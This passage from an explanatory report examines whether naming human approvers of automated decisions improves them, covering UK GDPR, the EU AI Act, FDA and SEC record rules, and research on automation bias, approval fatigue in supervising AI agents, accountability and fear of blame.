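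An employer in this position doesn't have to start reviewing everyone. Article 22C allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. A meaningful review before the decision removes the right to contest it under Article 22C, so a candidate rejected by a careful manager may have fewer rights than one rejected by software, although other rights, including those under equality law, still apply. This gives employers an incentive to try to avoid the safeguards by describing a quick glance as a review.

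For that reason, evidence of the review matters. Data Protection Report (2019), written when the old Article 22 still applied, described the ICO's advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Those reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. Reviewers also needed to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the software.

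The same 2025 Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process gives a human no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An approve button would probably be enough to avoid that label, even if the approver pressed it without reading anything. Parliament evidently chose not to apply this weaker test to ordinary organisations.

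The ICO's interpretation is not yet settled. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on the draft closed in May 2026 and that the ICO promised a final version for the summer. It also says that a statutory code, which courts would have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) records that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. In October the Commission asked for evidence about software agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says that the regulator mentioned human approval for high-risk actions as one emerging safeguard and suggested registering each agent to an owner. Registration would identify who is responsible for an agent but would not require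 that person to approve everything it does.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These are systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Calder's software, which picks accounts for suppliers' bills, falls under neither annex.

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use. For most systems, the article does not list what a log must contain or require it to identify an approver. As Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Article 12 also does not specify which records would show whether a claim such as "a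 person approves every external email" is true.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, from the European Commission's edition, mainly governs how systems are designed. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively. This means enabling them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Article 14 does not require the overseer to approve each output. A recruitment system could comply while ranking thousands of applicants without a person looking at each one, though the employer might then have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

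The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under *Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Six months could be too short for someone who learns only later that an automated decision harmed them.

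The Act does not require a deployer to publish its overseers' names, but oversight by anonymous people would be hard to prove. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority, what triggers an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is practical advice on proving compliance, and the Act contains no such list.

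The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, is much more specific. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must record when the system was in use, the database it searched, the input that produced the match and the identity of the people who verified it. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator, according to the Act's explanatory recital as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

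The two-person rule is the closest the AI Act comes to named approval, but it does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. If nobody has to verify the match, there may be no verifiers to identify in the log.

Article 26 sets separate rules for police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They must get authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding, except for an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They must document every use and may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. Whoever authorises the search need not check whether the resulting match is right.

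None of these duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 regardless.

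### Medicines and insurance claims

US rules for drug makers are more specific about what a signature must contain. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, governs the electronic records and signatures that companies use to meet the agency's other rules. A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The company must verify each signer's identity and link the signature to its record so that nobody can copy it onto another. Calder could add a similar field for meaning, so that Brandt's approval of entry 48213 might read "summary checked, invoice not opened", which would be more accurate than "approved".

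Part 11 also requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure what was there before. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of these requirements, including those on audit trails, but companies must still keep the records its other rules require.

The duty to review comes from those other rules. Before a manufacturer releases a batch of medicine, its quality control unit must review and approve the production records. If automated equipment performs a significant production step, the batch record must identify the person who checked it. Part 11 doesn't specify how long a check should take or what the signer should read. It also makes repeated signing easier, because somebody who signs several records in one session must enter both a user ID and a password, or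 an equivalent pair, only the first time.

Laws in several US states focus on the review. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. California also requires a written denial to the provider to include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, so the provider can question that person.

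Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial that involves medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A 2025 Texas law goes further in one respect by prohibiting reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. These laws leave insurers free to automate approvals but require a doctor's judgement for denials, where a mistake could leave a patient without treatment.

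### Rule 17a-4 and the audit-trail alternative

The SEC appears at first to have accepted an audit trail in place of an older safeguard. Rule 17a-4 governs the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. From 1997, it required firms that kept these records electronically to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, often called WORM, for "write once, read many". In October 2022, the SEC adopted an audit-trail alternative, which took effect in January 2023.

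A firm that chooses the alternative may store records in an ordinary system that allows changes, but the system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including the identity of the individual responsible where applicable. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record, so it can correct a mistake without erasing the evidence of it.

The SEC's 2022 change to Rule 17a-4 replaced a storage method and did not remove any approval, so a company that cites it as a reason to drop human approval has misread it. For example, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still requires a partner, officer or manager to sign to show that a firm has accepted a new customer account. Rule 17a-4 determines only how the firm may store that record. The audit trail also identifies whoever created or changed the record, who may be a clerk with no authority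 over the decision.

### Signatures and reviews

The rules differ in whether they require an identified person, a review of the decision, or both.

| Rule | Who must act | Must the record identify them? | What must they review? | What must the organisation record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Yes | The whole report and the firm's controls | A signed certification with each report |
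| GDPR, Article 22 | A person with real influence, unless an exception applies | No | The individual decision | No set approval record |
| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | A trained person with authority to change the outcome | Not expressly | Every decision and the data behind it, before it applies | How the person took part |
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | Overseers whom the deployer assigns | Not in the log | The system's operation, not each output | Automatic logs, for at least six months |
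| AI Act, biometric matches | Two competent people, with exceptions | Yes | Each match, separately | Time of use, database, matching input and verifiers |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Whoever signs | Yes | Nothing beyond what other FDA rules require | Name, time and meaning of signature, and later changes |
| California's insurance law | A licensed, competent clinician | Yes, in denials sent to the provider | Recommendation, history and circumstances | A written denial with the clinician's name and number |
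| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | The broker-dealer | Whoever changes a record, where applicable | Nothing | All changes, with the means to recreate the original |

Part 11 and FINRA's account rule concern signatures, so an inspector can test compliance by looking for the signature and checking who made it. California's and Arizona's insurance laws, the UK test and the biometric rule require a review, so a valid signature is not enough to show that the organisation complied. Sarbanes-Oxley is harder to classify because officers must state that they have reviewed the report, but the criminal penalties depend on what they knew. An officer who read the report carelessly may have known very little.

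A review is much harder to prove. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be approving without looking, or may be carefully checking software that is right 99% of the time. The ICO's findings on recruitment therefore relied on how managers worked, including whether they were likely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the decisions, rather than a formality. It is a technical paper and offers no legal interpretation.

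If an insurer's medical director signed 100 denials in five minutes, or one every three seconds, each signature could contain everything that Part 11 requires of a drug maker. But under Arizona's law, the insurer would still have to show that the director exercised independent medical judgement on every claim, and the signature times would be strong evidence that the director had not.

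## Do named approvers catch the machine's errors?

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 entries Calder's software proposes in a month are wrong. Brandt spends 30 seconds on each entry, catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects 2% of the correct ones. She stops 60 of the 100 errors, but she also rejects 198 correct entries, because far more entries are correct than wrong. The work takes about 83 hours, half her working month, or 1.4 hours for each error she catches.

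If the vendor improves the software until only 0.1% of entries are wrong, Brandt still has to look through 10,000 entries to find just ten errors.

| | 1% of entries wrong | 0.1% of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 4 |
| Correct entries rejected | 198 | 200 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 23% | 3% |
| Hours of review per error caught | 1.4 | 13.9 |

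Ten wrong entries would reach the ledger with the better software and no approver, compared with 40 with the worse software and Brandt's approval. At five minutes each, re-examining the 206 entries rejected at the lower error rate would also take a clerk 17 hours, and all but six of those entries would be correct.

The 60% and 2% are invented, and measured rates are hard to find. Even detailed models tend to use assumed rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food benefits. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at and that each error is caught or missed independently of the others, though a tired reviewer's misses would probably come in clusters.

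### When a check pays for itself

Fourteen hours per error might be well spent if each missed error cost Calder more than that to put right. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Let R be the cost of repairing an error that the reviewer finds, and c the cost of one that slips through, both in minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts that are wrong exceeds

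κ / (c − R)

If Brandt finds 60% of errors in 30 seconds, κ is about 0.55 minutes. At an error rate of 1%, she should look at entries if a missed error costs at least 55 minutes more than a caught one. At 0.1%, it would have to cost about nine hours more. (This is less than the 14 hours in the table because the first few seconds of a search are the most productive, so a glance can be worthwhile when a full 30 seconds is not.)

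Correcting entry 48213 took two new entries and some of an analyst's time, probably much less than nine hours. A payment to a fraudster could cost far more. So with the better software, Calder would have reason to keep checking large payments but not most routine entries. The model also leaves out the cost of rejecting correct entries, which would raise the threshold further.

A less obvious prediction is that better software will speed up the work without reducing the number of errors that get through, as long as checking remains worthwhile. A reviewer who knows the error rate spends less time on each draft as the software improves, and so misses a larger share of the remaining errors, which cancels out the improvement.

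A reviewer who overestimates the software's accuracy catches fewer of its errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment involved no people, but people have a similar problem with rare errors.

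### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The table has Brandt catching 60% of errors at either rate, which is probably too high for the second column. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport screeners search bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a find. If Brandt's catch rate fell to 40% with the better software, she would find four errors a month and spend nearly 21 hours reviewing for each one.

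Good software also gives the approver less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents are now losing their oversight skills in the same way.

The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets. The Claude and GPT agents made errors on fewer tasks than the others, and 85% of their faulty attempts came from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement. Another 13% came from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 47% for the weaker agents. Anyone can spot a cell that displays an error message, but entry 48213 was an error of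 judgement and looked just like a good entry on Brandt's screen.

Seeing the software's answer can also make a reviewer less watchful. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which someone follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. Eighty students flew simulated flights, some with an automated aid that told them when and how to respond to events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

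Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that their gauges were always right and the aid was not.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. So Calder shouldn't go back to drafting entries by hand because of automation bias, though there is good reason to expect Brandt to catch fewer of the software's errors than her skill as an accountant would suggest.

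In a second experiment, with 144 students, three obvious remedies made no significant difference: adding a second person, ordering students to verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. These results may not apply to experienced controllers, since the students had completed only four short flights and the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Even so, a firm should not assume that adding a second approver will halve the number of missed errors.

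### Professionals who overrule software

Some approvers almost never overrule the machine. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi predicts whether prison inmates will reoffend, and staff press one button to validate the result or another to modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the system 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions prove right. Agreeing isn't always a mistake, because an inmate with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be riskier than most. But staff change only about 3% of results, so they can't be correcting many errors.

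The same paper describes two experiments that imitated this arrangement. Wrong advice did the most damage when participants saw it before making their own judgement. Calder could ask Brandt to choose an account before she sees the software's choice, but that would use up most of the time the software saves.

Overruling the software more often does not necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied bail judges in a large US city who received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the study compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

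The judges' overrides raised misconduct, such as missed court dates and new offences, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

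Calder could find out whether Brandt's overrides are any better than chance by recording how many of her rejections turn out to be right.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied reviewers who had no information that the software lacked. They asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. Participants chose between almost identical recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. Some had to submit their chosen recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

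Being able to adjust the algorithm's recommendations made participants more willing to use it, by 7 percentage points, and more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. They received no feedback on their accuracy and saw only the same short profile of each student that the algorithm used, so it may be unreasonable to expect them to have found its mistakes. An approver who sees only the software's summary is in much the same position.

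Lending provides a better test of professionals who have time and information of their own. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a Chinese company whose loan officers receive an AI recommendation, interview the applicant for about half an hour and then make the final decision. Compared with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, the officers reduced profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, although they increased it in 52% of cases.

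Officers added more value when they used information that was hard to put into the model, such as whether a borrower's family would help or the reasons behind a lawsuit. They did worse with complicated applications, during the busiest hours and just before dinner. They also did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or were behind on the number of loans they had approved. Complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation in their results than incentives or extra information did. These officers had half an hour per decision, about 60 times as long as Brandt has in the example.

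*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, in which giving a human adviser the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not make the advice worse. As with the loan officers, this is evidence that the humans did little harm on average, not that they caught many errors.

### Accountants and people who supervise agents

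The study closest to Brandt's job is *Human + AI in Accounting* by Choi and Xie (2025), who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that accountants who used AI finalised monthly statements 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers with 12% more detail.

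The software attached a confidence score to each suggestion. Senior accountants tended to step in when the score fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept even suggestions marked as uncertain. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction. About 62% of those surveyed said they were worried about AI errors, so knowing the risk was evidently not enough to stop people relying on the software.

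These results are better evidence of speed and detail than of accuracy. A ledger that separates bonuses from salaries can still show a bonus in the wrong month. The firms had also chosen to adopt the software, so they may already have been better run than others. To address this, Choi and Xie registered an experiment in which about 300 accountants would categorise transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI and some without.

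For Calder, the difference between senior and junior staff suggests that an experienced approver reviewing a short queue of uncertain entries would catch more errors than an inexperienced one reviewing every entry. But this depends on the confidence scores. If the software gave a high score to the account it chose for the maintenance bill, entry 48213 would never have reached the short queue.

People who supervise software agents face more decisions, each of them smaller. A coding agent may ask for permission to read a file, run a command or change a line of code many times in one task. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

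Both shortcuts save time and usually work. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests omit something important, which is when a supervisor is most needed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotation of reviewers and training to recognise fatigue. Their position paper gives no figure for how many harmful actions approvers let through. The evidence they collect supports the view that frequent requests weaken attention, but a firm can't use it to work out how much protection its approvals still provide.

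### Does accountability make approvers check harder?

Brandt might read decisions more carefully if she must answer for approving them. Some experiments support this. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among those whom the experimenters held accountable.

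Mosier, Skitka and colleagues got a different result with airline pilots. They put the pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. The experimenters' instruction may have added little because pilots are already answerable for their passengers' lives. Brandt may be more like the pilots than the students, because a controller has a career and a reputation to protect whether or not the software logs her name.

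The hiring study *Check the box!* tested reminders that an employer might give. Its 93 participants, mostly students, used an AI-based dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening the applicants' details. One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that they were responsible for the decision under the GDPR and would have to explain their reasoning afterwards. A third read that similar systems made errors and that they should check all the relevant information.

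People who read the reminder of responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the basic group. In the second, they spent about twice as long reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

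Neither message led to significantly better choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. Across all participants, those who checked more chose better. People who read the warning rated their decisions more highly than the basic group did, although their choices were not significantly better, so an employer that relied on reviewers' own reports would have concluded that the warning worked.

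Together with Skitka's training result, this suggests that Calder would gain more by telling Brandt how its software fails than by reminding her that she is responsible. If Calder told her that the software often misses bills covering several months, she would know which invoices to open.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

The effect of accountability may also depend on what a person has to answer for. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer only for how it turned out. Calder could hold Brandt to process accountability by asking whether she opened the invoices she should have, or to outcome accountability by counting the wrong entries she approved.

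In early experiments, people mostly did better when they had to answer for how they made a decision than when they had to answer for its outcome. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates argued in 1996 that outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well without telling them how. Other researchers found that people who answered for outcomes were more likely to persist with failing plans, perhaps because they were anxious about being judged. But most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results.

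In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), 1,850 volunteers spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process or both. Half of the process score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts and citing sources, and half came from fellow forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.

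The study scored the groups' combined forecasts on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (the worst possible). The group accountable for outcomes scored 0.28, the group accountable for both outcomes and process scored 0.30, and the group accountable for process scored 0.33. The gap between the process and outcome groups grew over time. Forecasters who weren't accountable for either scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited them separately and they were not well matched with the others. The process group, however, wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts.

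The advantage of outcome accountability probably depended on feedback. Forecasters in the outcome group learned how accurate they had been several times a month and could adjust their methods. Brandt rarely learns about an error she has missed. Calder found entry 48213 only because it put repairs over budget, and a smaller error could go unnoticed for years. Unless the firm looks for missed errors, for instance by reworking a sample of approved entries, outcome accountability would punish her for the mistakes that happened to be found and teach her little about the rest.

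Process accountability is easier to apply because the software can record whether Brandt opened an invoice, though not whether she understood the service dates. If Calder rewarded her for opening invoices, she could open hundreds without reading them. The forecasters' scores partly avoided this problem because other people judged their reasoning. A colleague would learn more by discussing ten of Brandt's approvals with her each month than by counting her clicks.

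The Chinese lender introduced a form of outcome accountability in July 2024, when it began to count recent loan defaults explicitly in evaluating loan officers, instead of concentrating on how many loans they approved. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of information from interviews, and that most of the incentive problems, including personal connections, did less damage. But complicated cases and fatigue did more damage, probably because the officers now had more to think about. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed.

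Accountability can also change decisions without improving them, because people may choose what is easiest to defend. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased judges' lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges face less serious consequences for a lenient decision that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it.

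### Publishing the name of the auditor

Changes in the rules for auditors provide a rare test of the effect of naming alone. In Britain, the partner in charge of an audit used to sign the report in the firm's name, but since 2009 has had to sign in their own. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li reported in 2013 that audit quality improved after the change on several measures, including fewer unusual accounting adjustments in companies' profits and more frequent qualified opinions from auditors. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners did more work or charged more for the risk.

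In the United States, audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit on a public form since 2017. In a 2019 study, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues compared affected companies with others and found little evidence that audit quality improved just after the change.

The two rules differ in ways that might explain the different results. A British partner personally signs a document that shareholders receive, while an American partner's name appears in a separate filing that few shareholders may read. But the British rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious, so signatures may not account for all of the improvement. The American result is a reason not to expect much from disclosure alone.

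In both countries the audit firm already knew who was in charge, so the new rules changed only what outsiders could see. Outsiders never see Calder's approval log, so adding Brandt's name to it doesn't change even that. An audit partner also has a team and several weeks to respond to the added pressure, while Brandt has 30 seconds per entry.

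## How does fear of blame change the review?

When Brandt doubts an entry, she can make the mistake of approving a wrong one or rejecting a right one. If Calder's managers blame her more for one mistake than the other, she has a reason to favour the one that brings less blame, even if it is worse for the firm.

A simple model shows how far she might lean. Let p be the probability, in Brandt's own estimation, that a proposed entry is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following a wrong proposal, and V the blame she expects for overriding a right one. If she approves the entry, her expected blame is pF. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − p)V. An approver who cared only about blame would therefore override when pF is greater than (1 − p)V, which rearranges to

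p > V / (V + F)

If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and Brandt overrides any entry she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If V is four times F, the threshold is 0.8, so she approves some entries she believes are probably wrong. If F is nine times V, the threshold is 0.1, and she overrides many entries she believes are probably right.

Calder can calculate its own best threshold by replacing blame with costs. If approving a wrong entry and rejecting a right one each cost the firm $100, its best threshold is 0.5. The table shows the firm's average loss when Brandt uses a different threshold.

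| Blame Brandt expects | Her threshold | Entry with a 30% chance of being wrong | Entry with a 70% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both mistakes | 0.5 | Approves (costs $30) | Rejects (costs $30) |
| Four times as much for a wrong override | 0.8 | Approves (costs $30) | Approves (costs $70) |
| Nine times as much for a wrong approval | 0.1 | Rejects (costs $70) | Rejects (costs $30) |

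Unequal blame isn't always harmful, because one kind of mistake may take longer to fix than the other. If re-examining a rejected entry takes a clerk five minutes and correcting a wrong one later takes an hour, Calder's best threshold is 5/65, or about 0.08. An approver who expected nine times as much blame for a wrong approval would then do almost what the firm wants, while one who expected equal blame would approve too many wrong entries.

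F and V also depend on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose the penalty for approving a wrong entry is ten times the penalty for rejecting a right one. If only one wrong entry in 40 is discovered, but every supplier complains when Brandt delays their bill, F is a quarter of V. Her threshold is then 0.8, even though Calder thinks it punishes missed errors severely.

The model assumes that Brandt has already formed an opinion about the entry. Doubling both F and V does not change the threshold, but it might make her examine the entry more carefully before she decides.

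### Bail judges and their cover

A recommendation can change how much blame a person expects, even if it contains no new information. Albright tested this in a study of bail in Kentucky, which found that recommendations made judges more lenient. A court officer described each case to a judge by telephone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The officer could also report a risk level based on a checklist of up to 24 points, where 0 to 5 was low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

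In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The scoring stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk". Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have made no difference if they treated it purely as information about risk.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges set no money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend in high-risk cases.

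The narrower estimate of 30–40% comes from comparing defendants just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got a recommendation of leniency. Even before the law, judges gave lenient bail more often to defendants just below the line, by 6.5 percentage points, partly because of the label "moderate". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. That increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the rate of lenient bail just above the line, which was 16%.

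The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they were already doing in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect to as little as 4.6 points, or about 30%. As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have been surprised by a "low risk" label in these cases, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

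Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. Releasing someone looks like a mistake if they then commit a crime, but if the judge detains them, nobody can find out whether they would have offended. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, which lowers F in the model. A judge who began with equal F and V would have a threshold of 0.5. Halving F would raise it to 0.67, so the judge would sometimes follow a recommendation that seemed more likely wrong than right.

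Some anecdotes fit this account. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

But the Kentucky data contain no measure of blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because following it meant they didn't have to give a reason. The abstract of a later version of Albright's paper more cautiously attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and doesn't mention liability. The study also doesn't establish whether the more lenient decisions were better.

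Software designers may need to give people less advice if there is a penalty for rejecting it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who uses private information and a recommendation to choose between a safe and a risky option. Rejecting the recommendation carries its own penalty, for example because it may trigger an audit. Under certain assumptions, the larger the penalty for rejecting a particular recommendation, the less often the software should make it. Calder's software could apply this by leaving the account blank when its confidence is low, so that Brandt would have no proposal to overrule.

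### Judges before an election

Elected judges expect more blame as voting approaches, while their software stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared bail judges up for re-election in 2017 with colleagues who were not. Just before the election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

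When the algorithm recommends detention, V is the blame a judge faces for releasing someone who then commits a crime. An opponent can use that crime in a campaign against the judge. The model predicts that a higher V raises the threshold for overruling the algorithm, so judges overrule it less often.

The change did little for the public, because rates of pretrial misconduct hardly moved. This is slightly surprising, since most judges in the same researchers' larger bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. One possible reason is that the change affected few cases. Angelova and colleagues report that the algorithm recommended detention in only 20% of the 38,953 cases, and that just 17 of the 55 judges were up for re-election. With so few judges, the study could easily have missed a small improvement, but its results don't support the idea that more public scrutiny leads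 judges to use algorithms better.

Fear of blame might also explain why the better judges in the larger study were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. Albright suggests that a violent crime by one released defendant may increase scrutiny of lenient judges, making it riskier for them to release anyone else.

### Missing what the software found

Radiologists risk a lawsuit if they overlook something software has flagged on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment, published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one of the two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

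In every version of the case, the radiologist missed the patient's bleeding. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

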